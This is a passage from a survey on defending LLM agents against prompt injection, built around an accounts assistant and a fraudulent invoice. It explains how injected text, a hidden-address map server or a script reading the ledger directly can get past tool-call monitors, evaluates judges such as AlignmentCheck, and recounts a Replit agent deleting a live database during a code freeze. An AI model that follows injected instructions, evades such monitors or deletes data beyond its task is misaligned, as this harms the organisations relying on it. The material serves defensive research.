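The same method handles rules that Schneider's monitors can't enforce. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that wants every incident ticket resolved or escalated before the agent finishes. A check on the plan can establish that every path includes that step, but not that the ticketing system will be working when the agent gets there. The checker also treats a loop as if it might run any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

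Most agents have no complete plan to examine, so a checker has to work from the history of the run. Zhou and Zhang describe several systems that do this. One of them, by Palumbo and colleagues, records events as a graph and applies rules in Datalog, a language that derives new facts from recorded ones. A ledger rule in that style might look like this:

```
from_ledger(E) :- reads(E, ledger).
from_ledger(F) :- from_ledger(E), feeds(E, F).
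violation(F)   :- from_ledger(F), mails_outside(F).
```

The first line marks any event that reads the ledger. The second marks any event that uses the output of a marked event, however long the chain. The third reports a violation if a marked event sends mail outside the company. Unlike the two-state rule, this one allows a message that doesn't depend on the ledger. It can also track ledger entries through a saved file into a later run if the graph covers both runs.

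Its precision depends on the `feeds` facts, and somebody has to decide which events feed a message that a language model wrote. If the ledger was in the model's context, the cautious assumption is that it feeds everything the model writes afterwards. That brings back the two-state rule, unless the system hides data in variables as CaMeL and Fides do. AgentArmor instead uses another language model to trace the influences. Xiang and colleagues warn that this model reads the raw outside text, so an attacker can try to mislead it too.

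People also have to write rules for each area of work. *Bounded Agents* (2026), which tests restrictions on combinations of actions, needed a separate set of forbidden combinations and a separate way of classifying actions for each of AgentDojo's four environments.

### Evidence and authority

An integrity label records whether a source is trustworthy, but not which decisions the source may make. Zhou and Zhang would require suitable evidence for a choice within the grant and an authorised source to expand the grant, as in the example of Alice and Bob.

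The supplier register, for example, is good evidence of a supplier's account number. But if the company labels the whole register "trusted", a note in it that reads "always round payments up to the next £100" could influence a payment as freely as the account number does. IntentCap's rules about which source may fill which field are one way to prevent this. A deployer can also authorise some influence in advance, such as by letting a manager's task list trigger a limited set of actions.

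Fides's exception for short answers has the problem of the one-word "yes" described earlier. If the planner uses the quarantined model to check whether an email thread contains a manager's approval, a fraudster's message in the manager's name could produce a "yes" that releases £1,840.

Summaries make it harder to check who gave an approval. A model might condense a thread into "the amount was queried and has now been agreed", which no longer shows who agreed. Zhou and Zhang propose, as future research, linking each statement in a summary to the original message and recording which decisions that message's author may influence.

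### Routes around the checker

All of these mechanisms check tool calls, so they protect the ledger only if every route to it is a tool call that they can identify as ledger access. If the company also lets the assistant write and run scripts, a script could open the ledger's database file directly and upload it to a website. The two-state monitor would record a single action, "run script", and remain in its first state. The Datalog rule would find no `reads` fact for the ledger and report nothing.

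A tool can also do things that aren't in its description. Bühler and colleagues show part of a map server in which the function for looking up a place's details assembles an internet address from a list of character codes and contacts that address instead of Google's. Both the agent's request and the tool's description look normal.

Engineers respond with execution confinement, which restricts what a program can reach, whatever it tries to do. In AgentBound, each tool server has a manifest that lists the files, network addresses and secrets it needs, and an enforcement layer blocks everything else. The map server couldn't contact the attacker's address because that address wouldn't be in its manifest. Bühler and colleagues generated manifests automatically from servers' source code and sent 96 of them to the developers. Those who replied judged 80.9% of the manifests correct without changes.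 Enforcement added 0.6 milliseconds on average. However, a server can still misuse the access its manifest allows, for example by sending private data to a permitted address.

Narasimha applies the same idea to agents that manage Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. He assumes that an attacker already fully controls the agent. The agent can connect only to the name-lookup service, one language model and a gateway that checks its tool calls. Any code the agent generates runs in a temporary sandbox that holds no credentials and usually has no outside connection.

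The Kubernetes server can also refuse any request from an agent's account to delete a service or reduce it to zero running copies, even if the agent gets around the gateway with a stolen token. The company's payment tool would be equally hard to bypass if it checked the register itself. Narasimha's framework is a reference design with no measured results.

### What labels and sequence rules miss

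Most of these guarantees depend on correct labels. If a clerk has already copied the fraudster's account into the supplier register, Fides treats it as trusted and the payment goes through. Costa and colleagues mention that a company might upgrade a document to "trusted" after software has scanned it for injections, but they caution that this could weaken the guarantee because such scanners are sometimes wrong.

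Exceptions are another source of leaks. In the Fides experiments, the email policy allowed a message to go to someone outside the permitted readers if the decision to send it came from a trusted context, on the assumption that the user intended it. So if the employee asks the assistant to send the ledger to the auditor and the assistant picks the wrong auditor from a trusted address book, the policy lets the ledger go to a stranger. Prudentia has no general option to declassify data (remove its secrecy label). Kolluri and colleagues left it out because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends heavily on the situation, and they prefer to ask the user about each message.

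Labels on data also don't cover what an outsider can infer from the agent's behaviour. Suppose the assistant emails suppliers about early payment only in months when the ledger shows a large balance. The emails contain nothing from the ledger, but a supplier who receives one learns something about the company's finances. Ruling this out requires checking whether the assistant would have sent the same emails if the ledger had been different. Schneider's monitors can't make that comparison because they observe only one run. Costa and colleagues say that a strict guarantee would essentially mean forbidding outside calls after any confidential read, so Fides controls only direct flows of data.

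An injection can also do harm through what the agent tells its user. Some of AgentDojo's attacks only make the agent recommend a particular hotel, and Fides doesn't try to stop them. In the finance office, a false sentence in the assistant's summary, such as "the supplier has confirmed its new bank details by phone", might persuade the employee to change the register herself. Fides still keeps the "untrusted" label on such text, so the company could display a warning beside it.

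An agent can do damage even when all its data is trusted and nobody is attacking it. Kolluri and colleagues accept that label checks can't catch a model's own mistakes, such as misreading the task, and can replace human approval only as a defence against attackers. Bühler and colleagues cite an incident at Replit, where a coding agent misinterpreted some empty inputs and deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. The agent had access to the database. A monitor could easily have enforced a rule against deletions during a freeze, but someone would have had to write that rule beforehand.

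## What does it mean for behaviour to match a purpose?

When Replit's agent deleted the live database, the deletion was wrong whether or not a rule prohibited it, because it had nothing to do with the agent's task. A person watching would have seen that. To make the same judgement, a checker needs a definition of what it means for an action to fit a purpose.

Privacy researchers needed to define what it means for behaviour to match a purpose long before anyone built language-model agents. European rules let organisations collect personal data only for specified purposes and forbid later processing that is incompatible with those purposes. American rules let hospital staff use a patient's record for treatment or billing but not for gossip. An employee who has permission to open a record may therefore still break the rules by opening it for the wrong purpose.

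### Purposes as labels

Byun, Bertino and Li (2005), in *Purpose Based Access Control of Complex Data for Privacy Protection*, handled this by attaching purposes to data. Each item in the database has a set $A$ of allowed purposes and a set $F$ of prohibited ones, and each request must declare the purpose it is for. An administrator arranges the purposes in a tree, in which "marketing" might include "third-party marketing". The database grants a request with declared purpose $p$ if

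$$p \in A^{\downarrow} \quad\text{and}\quad p \notin F^{\updownarrow}$$

where $A^{\downarrow}$ adds everything below the allowed purposes in the tree, and $F^{\updownarrow}$ adds everything above and below the prohibited ones. If an address is open to every purpose except third-party marketing, a request for administration succeeds. A request for "marketing" in general fails, since that could include the third-party kind.

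The database also checks whether the requester may declare that purpose. Administrators grant purposes to roles and can attach conditions. For example, members of the e-marketing team who send out service updates might be able to declare that purpose only between nine and five.

None of this establishes that the declaration is true. A member of the team can declare "service updates" at ten in the morning, read the addresses and use them to advertise a friend's shop. The accounts assistant is allowed to declare "supplier payment" because paying suppliers is its job, but it could declare the same thing while following an injected instruction to collect account numbers for an outsider. A signed header that states an agent's intent has the same weakness.

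The 2013 thesis *Modelling and Enforcing Purpose in Privacy Policies* criticised researchers for mostly treating purposes as opaque labels with little or no meaning. In *A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies*, De Masellis, Ghidini and Ranise (2015) still found the available definitions ambiguous.

### Purposes as plans

*Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2012) gives the most careful answer. It defines an action as being for a purpose if the agent chose it as part of a plan to serve that purpose as well as possible. In its main example, a hospital physician who also owns a private practice that analyses X-rays sends a patient's X-ray to that practice and says he needed a diagnosis. Sending it is part of a good plan for treating the patient if the X-ray was unclear, but it was not for treatment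 if he could already read the diagnosis from the X-ray, because the step then added nothing.

An action can be for a purpose even if it fails to achieve it. To test whether this matches ordinary usage, Tschantz and colleagues showed 187 people short stories about a hospital case worker who shares a record with a specialist, under a rule that allows sharing only for treatment. When the case worker planned to treat the patient but the treatment failed, 95% said she had obeyed the rule. When she planned only to cut costs but the treatment happened to succeed, 71% said she had broken it and 24% said she had obeyed it. The stories stated her plan, which may have prompted people to think in terms of plans.

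To apply the definition, an auditor describes the situation as a Markov decision process, a model with a set of states, the actions available in each, and the probabilities of what follows. The auditor also assigns a number $r(s,a)$ to how far action $a$ directly serves the purpose in state $s$. The full value of the action is

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} t(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

where $t(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability of reaching state $s'$, $V(s')$ is the value of the best plan from there, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later results count for less. An action fails the audit if $Q(s,a) < V(s)$, because something else would have served the purpose better. It also fails if $Q(s,a) \le 0$ and the agent could simply have stopped.

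For the invoice, suppose the purpose is to pay suppliers correctly. A correct payment is worth 10, a payment to the wrong account −10, and everything else 0, with $\gamma = 0.9$. When the bank details on the invoice differ from the register, assume a 70% chance that the register is still right, and that asking the supplier always reveals whether it is.

| Action | Value if the details match the register | Value if they differ |
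|---|---|---|
| Pay the account in the register now | 10 | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 |
| Query the supplier, then pay | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| Mail the whole ledger to an outsider, then carry on | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 |

Only paying passes if the details match, and only the query passes if they differ. In the second case, paying at once fails even though the payment tool would accept it. Mailing the ledger fails in both cases, and also after the payment, when its value is 0 and the assistant should have stopped. The permissions and the list of actions are the same throughout, so the state determines which action is for the purpose.

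### The careful assistant and the leak

Suppose the details match and the assistant writes to the supplier anyway, as a precaution. The query scores 9 against 10, so the audit wrongly classifies it as not being for paying the invoice. The assistant did send it for that purpose, but planned badly.

Tschantz, Datta and Wing acknowledge in an earlier technical report, *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (2011), that their definition holds people to too high a standard, because people don't always find the best plan. If a rule allows data to be used only for treatment, an honest physician who plans badly comes under suspicion. A physician who uses data for profit, against the rules, may escape suspicion by planning badly. Agents also plan badly. The agent that tried to create an empty file before writing to it, and got stuck when Conseca's policy blocked that step,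 would fail this audit too.

Flagging an action only if it scores more than 1 below the best would allow the unnecessary query, but it would also allow mailing the ledger, which scores 9 against 10 in one column and 8.1 against 9 in the other. The numbers measure only how well the invoice gets paid, and for that purpose a leak is no worse than a short delay. The company could give disclosure a large negative value, but the numbers would then combine the purpose with a rule about secrecy. It seems clearer to keep that rule separate.

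The method also takes a lot of computation and modelling work. Tschantz and colleagues timed audits on a laptop of the time, using models of a physician's choices. One audit took between 1.3 and 27 seconds with 1,088 states, and up to 70 minutes with 16,250. A model of the finance office would need different states for different contents of the mailbox, and someone would have to supply all the values. The account is more useful for agents as a definition than as a program to run.

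### From the request to the authorised intent

Systems for agents usually start from what the user typed. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) defines three kinds of intent without making any claim about what is in the user's mind. The expressed intent is the request as the user stated it in a trusted channel. The inferred intent is the interpretation of that request by a model or other software. The authorised intent is the part of that interpretation that existing permissions allow.

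If a clerk writes "please settle the invoice that came this morning", those words are the expressed intent. The software might infer one payment of £1,840 to the account in the supplier register. If the clerk is only allowed to approve payments up to £500, the authorised intent includes no payment.

Each step can go wrong separately. If two invoices came that morning, the inference may pick the wrong one, and a check against existing permissions will not catch the mistake if both are payable. Zhu and Wang distinguish two guarantees. The first is that their gateway never allows more than the existing permissions do, whatever the model infers. The second is that it allows no more than the user asked for, which holds only if the inference is right. In their trials with real models, no unsafe action ran to completion, but the gateway accepted unsafe authority at rates between 9% and 27% in different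 model runs, always as drafts that nobody executed.

### Four conditions on every action

In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, Siu, He and colleagues (2026) argue that an action is secure or insecure only in a particular context. The context includes the user's request, the trajectory so far, the agent's memory, the sources that have proved their identity, and a map of who may send information to whom. They require four properties to hold at every step and illustrate them with an assistant that finds recipes and orders ingredients.

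| Property | What it requires | How the cooking assistant could violate it |
|---|---|---|
| Task alignment | The objective is a permitted one, and the run so far serves it | Asked to order ingredients, it adds a frying pan that the recipe recommends |
| Action alignment | This particular action serves the objective | Asked to suggest recipes, it turns on the microphone and records the room |
| Source authorisation | The instructions behind the action come from an authenticated source | It pays with a card that the text of a recipe page specifies |
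| Data isolation | The information may go from its source to this recipient | It mentions one user's grocery budget to another user |

The last row deals with the problem that slack created in the planning account. Mailing the ledger to an outsider violates data isolation, no matter how little it delays the payment.

Siu and colleagues then combine the four into one formula. In slightly simplified notation, an action $a$ is secure if and only if

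$$
\begin{aligned}
& o \in O \;\land\; H_{\text{run}}(\tau, o) = 1 && \text{(task alignment)}\\
\land\;& H_{\text{act}}(a, \tau, o) = 1 && \text{(action alignment)}\\
\land\;& \forall s \in I:\; s \in S_{\text{auth}} \,\lor\, H_{\text{act}}(a, \tau, o) = 1 && \text{(source authorisation)}\\
\land\;& \forall s \in D,\ \forall s' \in D':\; (s, s') \in R && \text{(data isolation)}
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $o$ is the objective in the user's request, $O$ is the set of permitted objectives and $\tau$ is the trajectory so far. The functions $H_{\text{run}}$ and $H_{\text{act}}$ return 1 if the run or the action, respectively, serves the objective. $I$ contains the sources of the instructions that led to the action, $S_{\text{auth}}$ the authenticated sources, $D$ the sources of the data the action sends and $D'$ the recipients of that data. $R$ lists the permitted flows.

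The exception in the third line makes sense, because a user who says "follow this recipe" wants the assistant to obey an unauthenticated web page about the oven temperature, and setting the oven serves the objective. But the second line already requires $H_{\text{act}} = 1$, so any action that passes the second line also passes the third, and the source of an instruction never affects the result as the definition is written.

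This contradicts the payment card example. Siu and colleagues say that paying with the card serves the user's objective but still violates source authorisation, yet their formula would accept the payment. The formula would also accept the payment to the fraudster's account if whoever computes $H_{\text{act}}$ thinks that paying the account on an invoice is a normal way to settle it. Deleting the exception would stop a recipe from setting the oven temperature. A better condition would specify which details an outside source may supply, as IntentCap's rules do, so that a recipe could set the temperature but not choose the card.

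Definitions also differ on which objective an action should serve. Siu and colleagues judge each action against what the user asked for. The later *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) defines action alignment in terms of the objective the agent is currently pursuing. Suppose an injection has caused the assistant to collect the ledger for an outsider. Opening the ledger serves that objective, so it passes action alignment but fails task alignment under the later definition, whereas it fails both under the earlier one. With the later definition, an investigator can therefore distinguish an agent pursuing the wrong goal from one taking a wrong action towards the right goal.

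Siu and colleagues call their functions oracles, meaning that the functions describe the information a perfect check would need. Nobody can yet compute them reliably, so working systems approximate them, often with another language model.

### What the deployer set the agent up to do

Zhu and Wang's certificate and the formula above measure behaviour mainly against the user's request. But the user may ask for something the deployer never intended. Siu and colleagues cover this by also comparing the run with the developer's instructions, though their combined formula doesn't include that comparison.

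A group at Microsoft makes the deployer's purpose the standard. Copty, Haiby and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, draw on three trusted sources: the organisation's policies ($O$), the responsibilities of the role that the agent fills ($R$), and the developer's configuration ($D$). When they conflict, the order of precedence is

$$O \succ R \succ D$$

A lower source may fill in what a higher one leaves open, but it cannot permit what a higher one forbids. If the developer's instructions let the assistant accept new bank details after an email from the supplier, but company policy requires a phone call, the assistant must follow the policy. The user's intent is not a trusted source, because a user may be mistaken, want something outside the agent's job, or be an attacker.

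From these sources, software extracts an Intent Profile with five parts. For the accounts assistant it might read as follows.

| Part of the profile | Accounts assistant |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Pay approved supplier invoices correctly and on time |
| Function | Match invoices to approvals, query suppliers, make payments |
| Tools | Pay only accounts in the supplier register |
| Data | Use the ledger to check invoices, and never show one supplier another's prices |
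| Boundary | Refer any change of bank details to an employee |

Let $a_t$ be the agent's behaviour at step $t$ of a run $\tau$ with $T$ steps, $h_t$ the context at that step, and $P$ the profile. $C(a_t, h_t, P)$ is 1 if the behaviour is consistent with the profile and 0 if not. Copty and colleagues say that $\tau$ shows Intent Preservation if every step is consistent with the profile, and Intent Drift if any step is not. Since $C$ is always 0 or 1, multiplying its values together gives the two conditions:

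$$\text{Intent Preservation:}\quad \prod_{t=1}^{T} C(a_t, h_t, P) = 1$$

$$\text{Intent Drift:}\quad \prod_{t=1}^{T} C(a_t, h_t, P) = 0$$

An invoice with a fraudulent line is therefore an attempt to cause drift. The assistant preserves its intent if it treats the line as a claim to check, but drifts if it requests a payment to the new account, even if the bank refuses the request. Drift corresponds to what Hagverdiyev calls compromise, whether or not it causes harm.

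The definition covers only what an agent does wrong. An assistant that took no steps would satisfy the first formula, because there would be no step to fail it, even though the suppliers would go unpaid. The "purpose" part of the profile includes criteria for success, but a company would need another measure to check whether the assistant met them.

Nearly all the difficulty is in computing $C$, and Copty and colleagues don't claim anyone can do this perfectly. In their tests, detectors that used a profile outperformed those without one, but the profile may be incomplete. The experiments used short written summaries to represent the organisation's policies and the role. In a real company, this material is scattered across policy documents, access rules and operating procedures, and some of it is known to employees but not written down.

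### Three ways to be wrong

An agent's behaviour can therefore conflict with the user's task, the deployer's purpose, or the rules of the service that receives the request. In the cases below, suppose the bank requires a second confirmation for payments above £10,000 and forbids customers from splitting a payment to avoid this step.

| What the assistant does | Employee's task | Company's purpose | Bank's rules |
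|---|---|---|---|
| Pays the employee's own parking fine because she asks it to | Fits | Conflicts | Fits |
| Pays a different approved invoice from the one she named | Conflicts | Fits | Fits |
| Settles an approved £12,000 invoice in two payments of £6,000 so as to avoid the second confirmation | Fits | Fits | Conflicts |

A check against the user's request would pass the parking fine, because she asked for it. A check against the profile would catch it but might pass the wrong invoice, since paying approved invoices is the assistant's job. The split payment could pass both checks, unless company policy requires the assistant to follow the bank's terms. The bank's software might also miss it if it checks each payment separately.

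Each party knows something the others don't. The employee knows which invoice she meant, the company knows what the assistant is for, and the bank knows its terms but sees only the requests. An action should therefore have to satisfy all three, so that each party can only narrow what the others allow. If no action can satisfy all three, as when an invoice is due today and the person who could give the second confirmation is away, the assistant should stop and ask.

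### Vague, mixed and hidden purposes

Many people doubt that purposes are precise enough to check behaviour against. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, argue that a check against the user's prompt is only as good as the prompt. "Fix this bug" does not specify which files the agent may change. "Read the file and follow its instructions" authorises whatever an attacker has put in the file. Filling some gaps requires facts about the user that are not in the prompt, and no model, however capable, can supply them. In April 2026, none of the 21 agent products that Wang and colleagues examined automatically checked actions against the prompt, while 15 asked the user to approve actions. This is evidence of what companies trust, but it does not show that automatic checks cannot work.

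The objection is right about borderline cases, but many cases are not borderline. Even without a precise definition of "pay this invoice", it clearly doesn't include mailing the ledger to a stranger. In borderline cases, the agent can ask the user. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which asking for clarification improved agents' task success by up to 74%.

An organisation can also work out the hard cases beforehand and turn them into ordinary rules. Tschantz and colleagues did this for a regional store of medical records that physicians may read only for treatment. They compared reading a patient's record with spending the same time on general medical study. If the physician had a 1 in 10,000 chance of seeing the patient, reading the record counted as being for treatment only if it improved treatment about 9,700 times as much as study did. The resulting rule is that physicians shouldn't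 read a record unless they have reason to expect to see that patient. This reply concedes a lot, because the system then enforces the rule, and the purpose only helps someone write the rule.

Another difficulty is that one action can serve several purposes. The technical report by Tschantz and colleagues describes a man in Philadelphia with a business meeting in New York and a conference lecture in Washington. He would prefer to drive to either, but he can attend both only if he flies. The conference's auditor might say that his flight to Washington was not for the lecture, because he would have driven if he had cared only about the lecture. His employer has an even better reason to say that the flight was not for the meeting, since the meeting was in New York. Each has an argument for refusing to reimburse the flight, and Tschantz and colleagues admit that their account doesn't resolve the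 case.

A security check has to establish whether some permitted purpose would explain an action. It seldom has to divide the action among purposes in this way. If the assistant pays an invoice early, both to earn a discount and to please the supplier, and the company permits both purposes, nobody has to decide which was the real reason. For a rule that forbids a purpose, Tschantz and colleagues suggest investigating only the actions that would serve the forbidden purpose and that no permitted purpose explains.

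An auditor still can't catch a physician who refers patients to his own practice for the money, but only when their X-rays really are unclear. His record is identical to that of an honest colleague, so he has what Tschantz and colleagues call "tenable deniability". An auditor can prove a violation when no plan for the permitted purpose would have produced the record, but can almost never prove compliance. Tschantz and colleagues are not very worried about this, since such a physician is at worst doing the right things for the wrong reasons.

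That is reasonable for auditing past actions, but less so for deciding whether to trust an agent with the next one. A physician who refers for money will behave differently from his colleague once he thinks nobody will look at the X-ray. Copty and colleagues face the same limit in classifying requests, because they separate an employee who innocently asks the accounts assistant to plan a holiday from one who deliberately repurposes it, and the two requests could be worded identically.

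When an organisation can't tell from behaviour why someone acted, it can remove the opportunity to act for the wrong reason. Tschantz and colleagues expect that many hospitals would forbid referrals to a physician's own practice, or require a second opinion, even though this sometimes delays a useful test. The company does the same if it doesn't let the model that reads suppliers' mail choose the account.

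## How is behaviour compared with its purpose while the agent runs?

Even if the company stops the assistant from choosing the account, the assistant still makes other choices, such as whether to query an invoice and what to write to a supplier. These choices depend on what it has just read, so a checker can judge them only during the run. Researchers proposed re-evaluating permissions during use long before language-model agents existed.

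### Permission that can lapse

Park and Sandhu (2004), in *The UCONABC Usage Control Model*, observed that a right in an access matrix lasts until somebody revokes it, however often its holder uses it. The system normally checks the right only before access begins. This didn't suit e-books or music files, which a seller hands over but still wants to control, or personal data that people give to companies. Under usage control, the system decides whether to allow a use before it begins and can decide again while it continues.

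The decision can depend on three kinds of test. Authorisations compare facts about the requester and the object, obligations require someone to do something, and conditions concern the surroundings, such as the time of day. Use can also change these facts. For example, buying an e-book reduces the customer's balance, so the next purchase may fail. For the accounts assistant, the tests might be as follows.

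| Part of the decision | Accounts assistant |
|---|---|
| Authorisation | The supplier is in the register and the invoice has approval |
| Obligation | An employee phones the supplier about any change of bank details |
| Condition | The company has not frozen payments for an audit |
| Fact that changes with use | The amount left to pay on this invoice falls from £1,840 to zero |

A security model can treat the whole run as one long use of the company's authority, with a new decision at each tool call. The two-state ledger rule works this way. When the agent reads the ledger, the session's state changes, and the rule then blocks outside mail.

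Park and Sandhu provide a structure for these decisions, but somebody still has to write each test. Software can easily check whether an employee has recorded a phone call. It is much harder to test whether an email to a supplier helps get an invoice paid, and designers often use a language model for that.

### From the opened invoice to the finished run

Suppose the assistant receives the fraudulent invoice again, and the company hasn't yet made its payment tool check the supplier register. A checker could intervene at several points.

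| When the check runs | What it can see | What it can still stop |
|---|---|---|
| After the mail tool returns the invoice | The false bank details, but not what the assistant will do with them | The text reaching the model |
| Before the payment call | The amount, the account and the run so far | The payment |
| After the bank's reply | Which account received the money | Further payments, or a message telling the supplier it has been paid |
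| After the run | Every step and the assistant's final report | Later runs |

Copty and colleagues at Microsoft tested a filter for the first of these points. It rewrites or blocks incoming text using the Intent Profile, their summary of what the deployer set the agent up to do. In a simulation, agents fully refused 66% of malicious requests with the filter and 44% without it. DataFilter, an existing tool that relies on the agent's original instructions, also reached 66%. The profile helped more with harmless requests outside the agent's job, where it raised refusals from 49% to 85%, compared with 67% for DataFilter. However, the profile-based filter also reduced the share of legitimate requests that agents completed from 97% to 91%.

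A filter has to classify text before anyone knows whether it will do harm. For example, a line with new bank details is harmless if the assistant checks it against the register, and the employee may need to see it.

The check before the payment call can use more information. *PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same example, in which a user asks an agent to pay an invoice to account B and the invoice contains an instruction to pay account C. It separates trusted material, which includes the user's request and the deployer's policy, from everything the agent reads as it works. The amount may come from the invoice, but trusted material has to authorise the payee.

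PROVISO uses a neural network to learn this from past cases, with each piece of text labelled by its source, rather than enforcing it as a fixed rule. It also compares the proposed action with an alternative, because refusing can do harm too, in this case by leaving a supplier unpaid. In the simplest version, the alternative is to refuse, and the system blocks an action if its estimated probability of being unsafe exceeds a threshold. The developer chooses the threshold using development data (examples set aside for tuning).

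On four kinds of security task, Yan and colleagues found no existing defence that beat PROVISO on both security and usefulness. But a learned rule can misjudge the next invoice. Another version of PROVISO uses a restorable copy of the environment to test two ways of continuing, then carries out the better one. This works in a benchmark, but the company can't rehearse a real bank transfer and then undo it.

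The later checks can't prevent the payment, but they can reveal things the earlier ones couldn't. For example, the assistant might report that it "paid the supplier" when the bank's reply shows a different account. Only a check that includes the final report can find that contradiction.

### Judges that compare actions with the task

A model-based judge is a language model that assesses another model's behaviour. Copty and colleagues describe two judges that compare an agent's behaviour with the user's request. Task Shield checks whether each instruction and tool call contributes to the user's goals. AlignmentCheck, part of the open-source package LlamaFirewall, checks the agent's reasoning and actions for signs that another goal has replaced the user's.

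Either judge should easily object if the assistant mails the ledger to a stranger while paying an invoice. The fraudulent payment is harder to detect, because people usually settle an invoice by paying the account printed on it. A judge with no information about the register could reasonably classify the payment as serving the task. Neither judge would detect the employee's parking fine.

Xiang and colleagues give a similar example from programming. A developer asks an agent to investigate a bug report, which says to reproduce the bug by downloading and running a script. The script could steal passwords, and human developers fall for this trick too. Because running the script appears to serve the task, a company that wants to prevent it needs a separate rule against running unknown code.

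Some detectors examine the agent directly instead of asking a model to judge it. MELON, another system that Copty and colleagues describe, hides the user's request and checks whether the agent still makes the same tool calls. If it does, something other than the user is probably directing it. TaskTracker looks for changes in the model's internal activity after it reads outside text, but a company that rents its model from another firm usually can't see that activity.

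### Judges that compare actions with the job

Microsoft's detectors compare activity with the deployer's purpose for the agent. Before the agent acts, the first detector uses a request and its context to sort the request into one of four classes. Benign requests fit the agent's job. Out-of-scope requests fall outside it but are not attacks, while abusive requests are deliberate attempts to use the agent for something else. Malicious requests have an explicit aim such as stealing data or bypassing a control.

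To test the detector, Copty and colleagues needed examples whose correct class depended on the agent. Analysing a prompt injection, for instance, is a normal task for a security agent but not for a travel agent. Their software first set the agent, the action, the class, the difficulty and the type of attack, if any. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, then wrote policies and a conversation to match.

A second model, Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, checked the results. The researchers discarded samples that didn't fit their labels instead of relabelling them. Of 1,000 samples, 11 failed automatic checks and the second model rejected another 102, which left 887 samples across 35 agents. People who reviewed 100 of these agreed with 98% of the labels.

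The main measure was macro-F1. For each class, precision $p$ is the share of the detector's labels that are correct, and recall $r$ is the share of actual cases that it finds. The F1 score combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2pr}{p+r}$$

If a detector finds eight of ten abusive requests but also labels eight harmless ones as abusive, its precision is 50%, its recall is 80% and its F1 is about 62%. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class, so a detector can't score highly by doing well only on the most common class.

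The same model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, classified the requests with three different amounts of background.

| What the classifier received | Malicious | Abusive | Out-of-scope | Benign | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The interaction only | 41% | 70% | 2% | 60% | 43% |
| The interaction and the original policies and settings | 50% | 57% | 8% | 64% | 45% |
| The interaction and the Intent Profile | 72% | 86% | 76% | 82% | 79% |

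Giving the classifier the original documents barely improved its score, but giving it a profile made from them raised the score by 34 points. The improvement was largest for out-of-scope requests, many of which the classifier had labelled benign when it had only the original documents. It seems that comparing a request with a short list of permitted and forbidden work is easier for a model than working out that list from several documents while classifying.

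Part of the improvement may come from how the researchers built the test. They used MAI-Thinking-1 both to write the profiles and to decide which samples to keep. The remaining samples were therefore ones whose labels matched that model's reading of each agent's job, and the profile then gave the classifier a similar reading. Using separate models to write and classify the samples did not remove this connection.

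### What the comparison with AlignmentCheck found

The second experiment used completed runs from the AgentDojo benchmark. Software, rather than a language model, checked whether each attack had fully achieved its aim. Of 10,536 usable runs, 2,480 contained a successful attack, 7,959 contained a failed one, and 97 contained none. Each monitor read a whole run and scored it from 0 to 1 for how malicious it appeared.

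The main measure was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Take one run with a successful attack and one without. If their scores are $S_+$ and $S_-$,

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(S_+ > S_-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(S_+ = S_-)$$

In other words, it is the chance that the monitor scores the successful attack higher, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. This measure doesn't require choosing a score above which the monitor raises an alarm. The other columns below do, and Copty and colleagues set that threshold at 0.5.

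| Monitor | AUROC | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run only | 0.843 | 65.3% | 70.1% | 67.6% |
| Run and agent's settings | 0.897 | 68.4% | 91.4% | 78.2% |
| Run and Intent Profile | 0.949 | 75.9% | 93.3% | 83.8% |
| AlignmentCheck | 0.909 | 95.9% | 91.2% | 93.5% |

The profile-based monitor ranked the runs best but raised many more false alarms. Its precision and recall imply roughly 730 false alarms in about 8,000 runs without a successful attack, a rate of 9%. AlignmentCheck raised about 100, or 1.2%, and found nearly as many attacks. In a real office, where successful attacks are much rarer, most alarms from either monitor could be false.

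The AUROC comparison also depends on how the researchers adapted AlignmentCheck. It normally gives only a yes or no, so they modified it to produce a graded score. If one instead uses only whether its score passed 0.5, its AUROC works out as the average of its recall and the share of other runs it correctly left alone:

$$\frac{0.912 + 0.988}{2} = 0.95$$

This is as good as the profile-based monitor's 0.949. AlignmentCheck's published figure is therefore lower because of how its graded scores ranked runs on the same side of the threshold. That ranking matters little to a company that only wants to decide whether to stop a run.

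Copty and colleagues say that the profile-based monitor does particularly well when it must keep false alarms low, and a threshold above 0.5 should remove many of them. A deployer would have to find a suitable threshold for its own agent. Some of the false alarms may also have been cases where the agent did drift from its purpose. A run counted as positive only if the attack achieved its whole aim, so flagging an agent that followed half of an injected instruction counted as a false alarm.

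The experiment provides little evidence about false alarms in normal work, since only 97 runs contained no attack. It also covered just four agents, all using GPT-4o, an older model. In AgentDojo, the user's request is always legitimate, which suits AlignmentCheck. The profile should be most useful when a user asks for something outside the agent's job, but only the synthetic samples tested this case.

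These monitors also read each run after it had finished, so the figures don't show how well the monitors would do just before a payment, when they would have less to read.

### Weighing trust against risk

Once a judge has given a score, someone has to decide how much suspicion is too much. It makes sense to demand more confidence for a payment than for looking up a supplier. Shi and colleagues, whose survey used Rice's theorem to argue against fixed permissions, turn this idea into a formula. For a proposed action, they calculate

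$$\text{SMR} = \frac{T_B \times T_I}{R_P}$$

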